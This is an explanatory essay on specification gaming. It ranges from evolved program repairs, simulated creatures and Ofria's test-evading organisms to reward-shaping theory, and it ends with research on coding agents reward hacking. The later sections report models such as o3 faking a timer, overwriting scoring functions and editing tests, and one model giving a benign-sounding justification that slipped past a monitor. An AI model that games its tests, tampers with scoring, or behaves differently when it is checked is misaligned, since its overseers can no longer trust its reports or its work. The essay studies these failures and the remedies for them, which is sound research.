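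*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of GenProg's developers, describes what happened when the tests were poor. An early trial used a small web server with a security hole in the code for POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a server. The five tests covered normal behaviour, such as fetching a page, and none of them needed POST. GenProg closed the hole by removing POST altogether. Weimer compares the system to a child who gets into the bath as instructed and then points out that nobody mentioned washing. After the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg found a good repair.

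The sorting program that always returned an empty list came from an evaluation of GenProg by MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The tests checked only that the output was in order. To see why an empty list passed, let the output be y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. The list is in order if

yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1.

A list breaks this rule only if it contains a neighbouring pair in the wrong order. An empty list contains no pairs, so it can't break the rule, just as an elevator that serves nobody can't have a long recorded wait. Logicians call a statement like "every pair in the empty list is in order" vacuously true.

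The missing condition is that the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Weaker conditions would still let wrong outputs pass. A program could return all zeros if the tests compared only the lengths of the two lists, or drop duplicates and turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 if they checked only that the same values appeared. With the full condition, every list of numbers has exactly one correct output, but few objectives are this easy to specify completely.

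### The repair that deleted the answers

In another experiment, GenProg scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, but Lehman and colleagues report that they were clearly still broken on inspection. One program had deleted the files of correct answers when it ran, and with the files missing, the test gave a perfect score to that program and all its competitors.

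The sorting repair that returned an empty list gamed its test by exploiting a missing condition. The program that deleted files tampered with its test by destroying information the test needed. Adding a second condition stops the empty list, but comparing the two outputs more carefully doesn't help if the program can delete one of them. Making the test fail whenever a file is missing would catch this program, but not one that replaced the correct answers with its own output. The safest fix is to keep the answers where the program can't reach them.

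This single accidental deletion gave every program a perfect score, so the program that caused it gained no advantage over its competitors and the score became useless for comparing them.

A case involving the programming language PHP is harder to classify. The script that ran PHP's tests was written in PHP, and GenProg's test system ran it on the patched version of the language, so a patch that damaged PHP could also damage the script that tested it. Because the test system misread the result, a crash could count as a pass, and Weimer describes a "repair" that made the program crash every time. This resembles tampering because the patch interfered with its own test script, but it did so only by changing code that GenProg was meant to change.

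To stop runaway programs, the researchers also capped the processor time that a GenProg candidate could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which stayed within the limit because a sleeping program uses no processor time. Weimer recommends asking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass any given test.

### How many of the repairs were correct

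These anecdotes don't show how often GenProg's repairs were wrong. GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in large, widely used programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches behind that figure, along with patches from two related systems, AE and RSRepair. RSRepair tries random changes instead of evolving them.

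They applied each patch, ran the program on the test inputs and called the patch plausible if every output was correct. They then studied each plausible patch to see whether it removed the defect, and wrote new tests to expose the ones that did not.

| System | Patches checked | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches that only remove functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
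| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered only two of the 105 defects. The last column counts patches with the same effect as deleting one line or block of code, or as inserting a command that makes the program skip what follows. According to Qi and colleagues, 36 of the benchmark's 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the software did rather than bugs.

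The 304 implausible GenProg patches gave wrong output on the same inputs used to test them. Many passed anyway because the test scripts didn't check the output. For libtiff, a library for handling image files, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, which usually means no error occurred. GenProg reported 155 patches for libtiff, and 137 of them were implausible.

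The plausible patches failed for a different reason. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so deleting the feature made that test pass without breaking any others. In one libtiff case, a safety check sometimes rejected valid input. The tests included an example of such input but no dangerous input that the check should stop. The generated patches removed the check, which reopened a hole that attackers could use to run their own code. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary jobs such as decompressing files.

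Removing code is sometimes the right repair. To see how far deletion alone would go, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only switch code off. It deletes statements, forces a choice in the program to go one way, or makes a function return early. Kali found correct patches for three of the 105 defects and plausible ones for 27, compared with two and 18 for GenProg. Qi and colleagues don't recommend Kali for automatic repair, but they found that its patches often showed developers where the fault was.

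The obvious remedy is to write better tests. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again wherever it had produced an incorrect patch. GenProg found 13 new patches, all incorrect. After they added two more tests, it found no patches.

This seems to contradict Weimer, who reported that extra tests led to better repairs of the web server and the sorting program. But Weimer also gives a rule that fits both results:

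repair quality = min(quality of the repair technique, quality of the tests).

Improving poor tests helps until the repair technique becomes the limit. In the larger programs, GenProg may have been unable to make the right change, or unable to find it among the wrong ones. Its score gave little guidance, because most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so a half-finished repair scored no better than none. Prophet, a later system that learned from patches written by people, produced correct patches for 14 of the same defects, so an automatic method could fix some of them.

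Better tests produced no repairs here, but they were still an improvement. A developer who gets no patch knows that the bug is still there, whereas a plausible patch may lead them to release software with a new security hole.

### Towers that fall and poles that flip

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks controlling their joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues recount that the creatures instead evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, and that some added a somersault to travel further.

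A rough calculation shows why tall creatures scored well. If a uniform tower h metres tall topples without sliding, its centre moves h/2 metres sideways. Over ten seconds that is an average speed of h/20 metres per second, so a 10-metre tower scores 0.5 and a 20-metre tower scores 1, with no muscles. Towers are also easier to evolve than walking animals, because each small increase in height raises the score a little, whereas a leg may be useless until several joints work together.

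Sims solved the problem by letting each creature collapse before measuring its speed. The simulator ran without friction and with the creature's muscles switched off until its centre of mass stopped sinking, so a tall creature could not gain measured speed by falling over.

Peter Krčah later evolved creatures to jump, and two attempts showed him how hard it was to measure a jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced a tall tower that scored well while standing still, because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

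For the second attempt, Krčah scored creatures by the height of the block that had been lowest at the start. A motionless tower scores nothing on this measure, because its bottom block stays on the ground. Some creatures scored nearly ten times as well as before, but they did it by toppling rather than jumping. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

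Let h_k(t) be the height of block k at time t. Krčah's second score was

max over t of h_j(t), where j is the block that was lowest at the start.

A stricter score would look for the lowest block again at every moment:

max over t of [min over k of h_k(t)].

This value is high only if every part of the body is off the ground at the same time. A pole that flips over earns almost nothing, because its head is close to the ground when its foot is in the air. The two formulas are easy to confuse because both can be described as measuring how high "the lowest part" gets.

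Even the stricter score depends on an accurate simulator. When Sims evolved creatures to jump, some exploited a bug in the collision code. They shot into the air by knocking two corners of their bodies together in a certain way. All their blocks left the ground, so no measure of height would have revealed the exploit.

Fixing one loophole at a time doesn't always lead to a working objective. William Punch and some physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up the collaboration.

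### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during the test

In the cases so far, evolution exploited the score. In an experiment with digital organisms, evolution instead got around a check that a researcher had added to stop it from improving something.

*Specification Gaming Examples* attributes the experiment only to "a researcher" and cites a 2001 paper by Claus Wilke and colleagues. The researcher was Charles Ofria of Michigan State University, a co-author of that paper. Lehman and colleagues, including Ofria, name him in their account, and he had already told the story in an interview with Discover (2005).

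Ofria's organisms were short computer programs that copied themselves, sometimes with mutations. Organisms that could perform certain operations on the numbers they received ran faster, and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become resistant to harmful mutations without their also becoming faster. So after each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

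Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment supplied the same numbers every time. The organisms had evolved to respond to those numbers by not copying themselves. The test removed only mutants that copied themselves too fast, so it kept those that appeared not to reproduce. In the main population, these mutants received different numbers and copied themselves quickly.

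The organisms did not need to know anything about the test to do what Ofria called playing dead. Faster mutants kept appearing by chance, and the filter removed all of them except those whose speed didn't show up in the test. These then spread because they were faster, so the filter had in effect selected for organisms that behaved differently under test.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of numbers as the main one. A similar change completely solved a problem in a later experiment by other researchers, in which neural networks had to learn which objects were safe to eat. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so some networks scored well by reversing their last answer and ignoring the object in front of them. This no longer worked once the order was random.

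Random inputs helped, but the copying rates of Ofria's organisms still rose. The organisms evolved to use the randomness, performing only some of the time the operations that sped up their copying. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the main population.

Repeating the test would have only partly solved the problem. An organism that performs an operation half the time would pass ten independent tests only about once in a thousand attempts, but one that performs it a tenth of the time would pass all ten about 35% of the time and still gain some speed, though less than the first.

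The fix that worked was to drop the separate test. Ofria tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed any running organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors. Organisms no longer benefited from behaving differently under test, because Ofria was now measuring the behaviour he wanted to control.

### The program that paused Tetris

Programs that didn't evolve can also find this sort of loophole. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. The paper is dated 1 April and is partly a joke, but the program is real.

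The method uses two programs. The first monitors the console's memory while a person plays and identifies which numbers tend to rise as the game goes well. It compares these numbers in a fixed order, so a later number matters only when all the earlier ones are equal. The second searches for button presses that make the numbers rise. Murphy reported that this worked on dozens of games without modification, though some of the results were "hilariously bad".

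In Tetris, the player fits falling pieces together, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top of the screen. Murphy's program played badly and let the pile build up. Just before the last piece would have ended the game, the program paused it permanently.

The program paused Tetris when every way of continuing led to a loss. Pausing kept the numbers in memory from falling, and the objective did not penalise time spent doing nothing. Without a pause button, the program would have lost, since it had not learned to play Tetris well.

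*Specification Gaming Examples* includes two more tricks by the same software. In Bubble Bobble, it let its character die because the game then moved the character to a more useful place. In a hockey game it was about to lose, it used a bug to make an opposing player disappear, and got a draw. The first trick is within the rules, and a human player might consider it good play.

### A normal graph and a flying robot

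A recent case shows how little a score can reveal about what has evolved. *EC surprising us again* (4 March 2026), a post on a University of Tsukuba website, describes a student who was evolving soft robots in a simulator with a standard evolutionary algorithm. The graph of the best score looked as expected, starting low, rising over the generations and levelling off.

The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot. The video showed the robot flying away, because it had evolved to exploit a bug in the simulated physics.

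The post doesn't identify the bug, but Lehman and colleagues explain how a similar one worked in an earlier simulator for soft robots. To save computing time, that simulator moved forward in larger steps when a robot had few cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and the steps became so large that the bottom of a robot could sink into the floor before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the robot back out. Robots that vibrated in this way got free energy from every push and drifted quickly across the ground. The researchers raised the minimum size, changed how the simulator chose its steps and made contact with the ground absorb more energy.

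Sometimes an unusually good score is a sign that something is wrong. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a ship. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The programs applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot and awarded a perfect score. The sudden appearance of perfect programs in GenProg was suspicious for the same reason.

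The Tsukuba graph contained no such clue, because an algorithm that gradually gets better at exploiting a bug can produce the same curve as one that gradually gets better at walking. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look regularly at what their simulated solutions actually do. This takes a few minutes with a robot, but according to the Tsukuba post, many optimisation problems have nothing so easy to watch. To find out which of GenProg's patches worked, for example, Qi and colleagues had to study the code and write new tests.

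## Rewards for progress: the bicycle that circles and the boat that never finishes

Karl Sims could score every creature he evolved, because even a bad walker has some average speed. Other tasks, such as winning NetHack, give no reward until the end, and a beginner may never get that far. Designers often respond with reward shaping, adding smaller rewards for progress, like the 2 points that the Amsterdam elevator controller earned whenever a passenger boarded. But an agent may be able to undo its progress without penalty and then make it again, collecting the same reward each time.

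### The bicycle

In the late 1990s Jette Randløv, a doctoral student at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, worked on an agent that learned to keep a simulated bicycle upright. The agent received the bicycle's tilt, the angle of the handlebars and how fast both were changing, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean (Randløv 1998, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*). The only feedback was a punishment for falling over. On average, an agent fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres.

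Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and steer it to a goal. A beginner would never reach a goal a kilometre away by luck, so in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards it. They did not punish the agent for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage from them quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

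Suppose the agent earns one point for each metre it gets nearer to a goal 1,000 metres away. If it rides a bicycle in a circle with a 50-metre radius, it gets nearer for half of each lap, going from 1,050 metres away to 950, and earns 100 points. For the other half it rides away and loses nothing. After ten laps it has earned as much as it would by riding straight to the goal, and it can keep going.

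A direct ride, however, earns about three times as many points per metre as circling, so an agent that gave much less weight to later rewards would still do better to ride straight. The agent was also learning to balance, and it may have circled partly because that was what it could manage.

Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which also lists cases of badly chosen rewards, describes the bicycle as circling the goal instead of the starting point. That can't be quite right, because a bicycle on a circle centred on the goal never gets nearer to it and would earn nothing.

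Randløv and Alstrøm went on to solve the combined task. About 20 years later, other researchers trained a single agent to steer a simulated bicycle to a target without reward shaping, so a better learning algorithm can sometimes remove the need for shaping.

Other shaping rewards have produced similar loops. David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a robot soccer player for touching the ball, and it learned to stay beside the ball and "vibrate", touching it as often as possible. According to teaching slides from Brown University (2024), the rewards for touching added up to more than the reward for scoring, and the two are hard to balance.

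In 2017, researchers training a robot arm to stack Lego blocks had trouble with shaping even without a loop. In their account, quoted by Branwen, one version of the reward gave the arm 0.25 for grasping the block and 1 for finishing the stack. Some agents held on to the block and never stacked it, because letting go would have stopped the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The researchers couldn't drop the smaller rewards, because an arm rewarded only for a finished stack did not learn the task at all.

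### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course.

The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Its average score was still 20% higher than human players' and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

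The loop depended on the targets coming back. If each target had counted only once, the lagoon would have been worth three hits, and the boat would have had to go elsewhere for more points.

Clark and Amodei used the game's own score as the whole objective. It had no separate reward for finishing that the targets could outweigh, and this affects which remedies could work. In their article for DeepMind (2020), Krakovna and colleagues instead treat the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. That is a fair description of what the game's designers may have intended, since the targets lead players along the course.

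OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish, and asking people to judge some of its runs. Clark and Amodei wrote that even a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. They also suggested training an agent on many racing games so that it could learn their usual goal, but warned that the agent might carry over the wrong lesson.

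### Taking back the bonus

An obvious way to correct the bicycle's reward is to subtract a point for every metre it rides away from the goal. If it rides 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back, the original shaping reward gives it 10 + 0 = 10 points. The corrected reward gives it 10 − 10 = 0, however many times it repeats the loop.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For the bicycle this could be minus the distance to the goal in metres, so that the potential rises as the bicycle gets closer. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add this shaping reward to the original reward:

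F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds for any Φ, including a very bad one.

To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards for a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

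[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. After T steps, the sum has collapsed to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

This is a telescoping sum. If γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed limits, the first term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does. Every policy therefore gets the same total from shaping, and the original reward alone determines which policy is best.

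The proof that Klassen sets out uses action values. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states s′ and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average. This gives the Bellman equation for the shaped problem, with Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q*(s, a). Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so their order does not change. A similar identity holds for any policy, whether optimal or not, which means that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too.

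The theorem also has a partial converse. If an added reward doesn't have the potential-based form, it may make the best policy worse, and the designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment. Some such rewards might still be harmless, such as a bonus for touching the ball in a game where the ball can be touched only once. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the converse also relies on an assumption about how states can follow one another, and that Evan Porteus had published a similar result in 1975.

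A good potential speeds up learning because it estimates how well the agent can expect to do from each state. Ng and colleagues tried this on a grid where the agent lost one point per step and each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total reward the agent could expect on the way there. Wiewiora later proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that for several learning algorithms this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting with Φ(s) as the estimated value of each state. A bad potential is therefore like a bad initial estimate. If a river separates the bicycle from the goal, a potential based on straight-line distance will at first draw the agent to the bank, and the agent may take a long time to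 learn to use the bridge.

### How runs have to end

The telescoping sum leaves a term for the last state, and in a finite run that term may not be close to zero. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the last state depends on the policy, so the leftover term can favour one policy over another.

Suppose the bicycle starts 1,000 metres from the goal, the original reward is 100 points for reaching it, γ is 1, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. One policy rides to a spot 100 metres from the goal and waits there until time runs out. It earns nothing from the original reward but keeps 900 points of shaping. Another policy reaches the goal half the time and falls at the starting line the other half. It earns 1,100 points when it succeeds and none when it falls, so it averages 550. Under the original reward alone, the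 second policy averages 50 points and the first earns 0, but with shaping the second is 350 points behind.

The fix is to set the potential to zero whenever a run ends, whatever the reason. Both policies then get 1,000 points from shaping, and the second scores higher, by 1,050 to 1,000. Some individual rewards are odd, such as the 1,000 points for falling at the starting line, but they give every ride the same shaping total, so only the original reward distinguishes between rides.

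If γ is 1, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach a final state, after which it earns no more rewards. If γ is below 1, a run may go on for ever, but the potential must be bounded and the shaping formula must use the same γ as the agent's total reward.

A designer who checks individual rewards can easily think that this has gone wrong. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single moves round a loop may still earn positive shaping rewards when γ is below 1. If γ is 0.99 and the bicycle is 1,000 metres from the goal, moving 10 metres nearer in one step earns

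0.99 × (−990) + 1,000 = 19.9 points,

and moving back earns 0. Even standing still earns 10 points a step. With discounting, though, standing still for ever, repeating the loop for ever and riding straight to the goal all earn exactly 1,000 points of shaping. The loop becomes profitable only if somebody adds up the rewards without the discount, which is why the two values of γ have to match.

Later researchers have relaxed some of these conditions. Devlin and Kudenko, for example, showed in 2012 that the potential can change over time. But *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes another extension, a method for converting other rewards into potentials, that turned out to be able to change the optimal policy.

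### A mistake in the original reward

Potential-based shaping would have stopped the bicycle from circling because the underlying task, staying upright and reaching the goal, was sound. The fault was in the bonus that Randløv and Alstrøm had added.

Potential-based shaping would not have fixed the boat. If OpenAI had kept the game's score and added a potential that rose as the boat advanced round the course, the boat might have learned to steer sooner, but the shaping would have added the same amount to the total for circling as to the total for racing. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such shaping preserves the order of returns for all policies, not only which one comes first, so if circling beat racing on the game's score, it would still have done so with the shaping added.

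To make the boat race, the designers would have to change which policy is best, and the theorem shows that shaping cannot do this. They could add a large bonus for finishing. If human players averaged 1,000 points, the circling boat would have averaged 1,200, so a bonus of more than 200 points would make an average human race score higher than circling. But the boat might score even more by circling for most of the available time and crossing the line at the last moment. A reward based on finishing time would be closer to what the researchers wanted.

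### Language models that pad their work

A language model may take dozens of steps to solve a mathematics problem or fill in an online form. Developers often reward the steps as well as the final result, commonly using a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step. The language model could then collect extra reward by repeating steps, which is even easier in text than riding another lap on the bicycle.

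*Stop Summation* (2025) reports that rewarding a model for the sum of its step scores led it to produce more thinking steps in place of solutions. It proposes judging a response by its lowest-scoring step instead, because adding good steps can't raise a minimum. Step rewards still caused other problems. One way of comparing responses penalised those with more steps, so the model learned to put everything into a single enormous step. A run with doubled step rewards collapsed at training step 365, when reward and accuracy both fell sharply.

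Several other experiments ended in repetition. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found that under two existing methods of rewarding steps, the reward rose quickly while the outputs became repetitive and accuracy fell. Its own method, which ties each step's reward to the final result, did better. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques began repeating the same one. This raised its step reward while its reward for the right verdict fell. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes steps that were correct but added no information.

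Dividing by the number of steps doesn't solve this, because the model controls that number, much as the elevator scheduler controlled how many waits went into its average. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that some models split simple operations into many small steps to raise the proportion marked correct. If three easy steps are right and one hard step is wrong, the score is 75%, but splitting the easy part into 30 steps raises it to 97%. The paper also reports that, under another formula, models put the whole solution into one step, since a single correct step earns a perfect score.

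Many developers respond by penalising the repetition they have seen. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.3 when a model repeats itself without reaching the right answer, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) deals with agents that could rerun the same test command several times to look as though they were fixing and retrying. It adds a check that scores each step 0 or −1, so no sequence of steps can gain reward from the check. But an agent that does nothing also avoids such a penalty, so the penalty has to accompany a reward for getting something done.

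*What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for each field it fills in on a web form will learn to keep filling in fields and never submit the form. It recommends rewarding the steps only when the agent achieves the real goal. The agent then can't collect reward without finishing, though one that can finish might still add unnecessary steps first. This approach also gives up much of the benefit of shaping, because an agent that has never finished gets no reward for getting closer.

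Potentials avoid the loops without that restriction. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model write a formula for progress on each part of a task, then uses the formula as a potential. Even a formula that measures progress poorly can't change which policy is best, provided the theorem's conditions hold. Other rewards written by language models lack this guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus paid at every step can favour longer runs or delay the finish, and even a bonus paid once can change which run scores best.

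The protection also has a drawback when no attempt succeeds. If the potential is zero at the end of every run, a nearly finished attempt gets the same total as a hopeless one, so a method that learns by comparing totals can't learn from the difference between them. *Tev* (2026) therefore deliberately gives up the theorem's guarantee. It rewards changes in a measure of progress that reaches 1 only when the work passes the final check, and it doesn't cancel the reward for partial progress when a run fails. Undoing progress loses points, so going in circles gains nothing, and any run that passes scores higher than any run that fails.

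A policy that never passes can still average a higher score over many runs than one that sometimes does. If both start from zero, a policy that always gets to 0.9 will beat one that passes half the time and otherwise gets nowhere, just as the cyclist waiting 100 metres from the goal beat the one who sometimes arrived.

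## Coding agents graded by tests and run time

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run programs and try again when something fails. Developers usually score its work automatically, by whether the program passes a set of tests or how long it takes to run. GenProg used the same kind of score to evolve repairs to faulty programs, but it had no representation of what the programs were for. Language models can usually describe what the user wants, yet in 2025 and 2026 researchers found that capable models often cheated on their tests.

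### A program that was only fast on the clock

Most of the examples in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) come from o3, a model OpenAI released that year. METR, an independent evaluator, gave o3 tasks in software development and AI research. METR had first tried the tasks on people and other agents to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3's program found and returned that stored answer and kept the timer from measuring the real running time, so it looked correct and almost infinitely fast without calculating anything. In other tasks, o3 made every comparison with the right answer count as a match, or replaced the scoring function with one that always gave full marks. Everitt and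 Hutter would call much of this reward tampering, since o3 interfered with the measurement.

o3 cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common (30% of runs or more) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. The RE-Bench tasks let the model see the whole scoring function, which makes the function easier to bypass and may also suggest bypassing it. Visible scoring code may not explain the whole difference, because the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder than the HCAST tasks, and the software around the model differed.

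These counts are probably too low. The evaluators looked for unusually high scores and asked another model to flag cheating, then read the suspicious runs themselves. In a comparison on runs by an older Claude model, checking scores found three cases and the other model found four, with two cases found by both. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, and their formula gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 cases, one more than the five found in total. The numbers are tiny, though, and both methods may miss the same kind of cheating.

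METR also asked o3 whether one of its plans for cheating fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks where it had cheated, it reliably answered that what it had done was fine.

Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. The evaluators added different instructions to one of the research tasks and ran each version 20 times. o3 still planned to cheat in most runs, whether they asked it to solve the task as intended or told it not to cheat, and in 14 of 20 runs when they presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. They concede that this last scenario was still rather contrived, and that o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

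People attempting the same tasks could earn more by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one who cheated as the models did. People did occasionally start their clock late, which is also how some English hospitals met their waiting-time target.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* separately tested five models and also found that o3 cheated by far the most, often when told not to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both the judge and one of the five models, so the ranking of the Claude models is less reliable than the result for o3.

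### Tests that no honest program can pass

An expert may need a long time to tell whether a program is fast because it is well optimised or because it exploits the grading. Zhong and colleagues avoided most of that work by setting tasks that agents could pass only by cheating.

The researchers started from two existing collections, one of short programming problems and one of real faults in large software projects. They then had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions imply that a function should turn 2 into 4, for example, the "one-off" version of the tests demands 5 instead, and the "conflicting" version demands both 4 and 5. Agents were told to follow the written instructions and leave the tests alone. A program that follows the instructions therefore fails the tests, so the share of tasks an agent passes is its cheating rate.

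Badly altered tests could distort this measure, so for the large projects the researchers ran each one on the known correct repair and on the unrepaired program, and discarded it if either passed. That removed 8.8% of the one-off tests and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, leaving 349 tasks of each kind. The 103 short problems were not checked this way because they came without standard solutions.

Agents cheated far more on large projects than on short tasks. In the one-off version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the large-project tasks and 2.9% of the short ones. The table gives rates for the conflicting version.

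| Tasks | Instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | Loosest | over 85% | over 85% |
| Short problems | Strictest | 1% | 33% |
| Large projects | Strict | 54% | 49% |
| Large projects | Strict, with the option to stop and call a person | 9% | 12% |

The loosest instructions asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, so an agent that passed the tests had obeyed half of the request. This contradiction can't be the main reason for the cheating, because both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers removed the words about passing the tests.

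The strictest instructions told the agent to stop if a test was faulty and explain what was wrong with it. The option in the last row went further by letting the agent send a short message asking for a person and end the run. METR's instructions only told o3 how not to behave, which may be why they achieved so little. However, METR's tasks did have honest solutions, and o3 was also the less obedient of the two models in the table.

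These remedies worked better for some models than for others. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting large-project tasks under strict instructions and 55% under looser ones, and the option to call a person changed its behaviour much less than it changed other models'. Like the other Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, it cheated mostly by editing the tests, and making the tests read-only worked particularly well against this. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as writing programs that detected the test and returned a special answer, which works even if the agent can't edit the test. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original, possible tasks.

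Zhong and colleagues also used their transcripts to test monitors, which are language models that look for cheating in another model's work. Every pass was a cheat, so they knew the right answer in each case. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on large projects. In one case that a monitor missed, the task was to stop the software from preferring old settings. Opus 4.1's change kept the preference, but it described the change as keeping the software compatible with older versions, which sounds like good practice. The researchers could not tell whether Opus 4.1 had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

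GPT-5's 54% cheating rate on impossible tasks can't be applied to ordinary programming jobs, most of which have an honest solution. The models in this experiment also cheated more when the original task was easy, whereas Thaman and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found more cheating on harder tasks. None of the tasks here could be solved honestly, so the easy ones may have been easier to cheat on. In a large project, even a shortcut can require a good understanding of the code.

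Developers now run similar tests before releasing a model and publish some of the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when instructed not to cheat. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the instruction, while Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. The instruction seems to have helped the newer model in both tests but the older one only in coding. Anthropic has since released newer models, and none of these rates can be compared directly with those in the table because the tasks are different.

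### Training on a visible score

Companies train commercial models privately, so outsiders can't check which behaviour earned reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models themselves on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of grid puzzles with visible and hidden scores. Each model received the grid drawn in text characters and a list of possible moves, but no description of the goal.

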